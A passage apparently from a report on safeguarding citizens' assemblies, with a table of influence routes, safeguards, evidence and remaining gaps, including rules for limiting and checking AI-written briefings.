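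A panel judging an AI developer shouldn't get its briefing from that developer's own model. This rule is easy to follow because other models are available, but it does little when the panel is judging AI in general. In that case, people with opposing interests should write the briefing, and organisers should limit AI to tasks that someone can check line by line, such as translation.

### Routes, safeguards and remaining gaps

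| Route of influence | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the commissioner | Arm's-length organisers | OECD guidance; effect on results unmeasured | Remit and future contracts |
| Briefing | Opposed board must agree | Deliberative Polls use boards to check balance | Deadlock, false balance, options neither side wants |
| Speakers | Members choose | Tried in the Netherlands; members felt in control | Members know few names |
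| Speakers | Published criteria and invitations | Proposed; The Loop finds reporting poor | Exposes bias without correcting it |
| Facilitation | Random assignment, rotation, scripts | Experiments used random assignment and scripts | Leans that facilitators share |
| Ballot | Members amend and decide wording | Changed an Irish recommendation on abortion | Unknown options, sequence, counting rule |
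| Any published material | Release before the vote | OECD guidance; Irish records allow later checks | Private table talk; pressure on named members |
| AI briefing | Rival drafts from different models | Proposed | Omissions common to all models |
| AI answers | Published prompts and logs | Proposed | Slight leans; members' privacy |
| Any AI output | Testing before use | Tried in research | Slants nobody tests for |
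| AI text | Human sign-off | Tried in government consultations | Omissions and live answers |
| Developer's interests | Ban on its own model | Proposed; some models favour their makers | Interests the whole industry shares |
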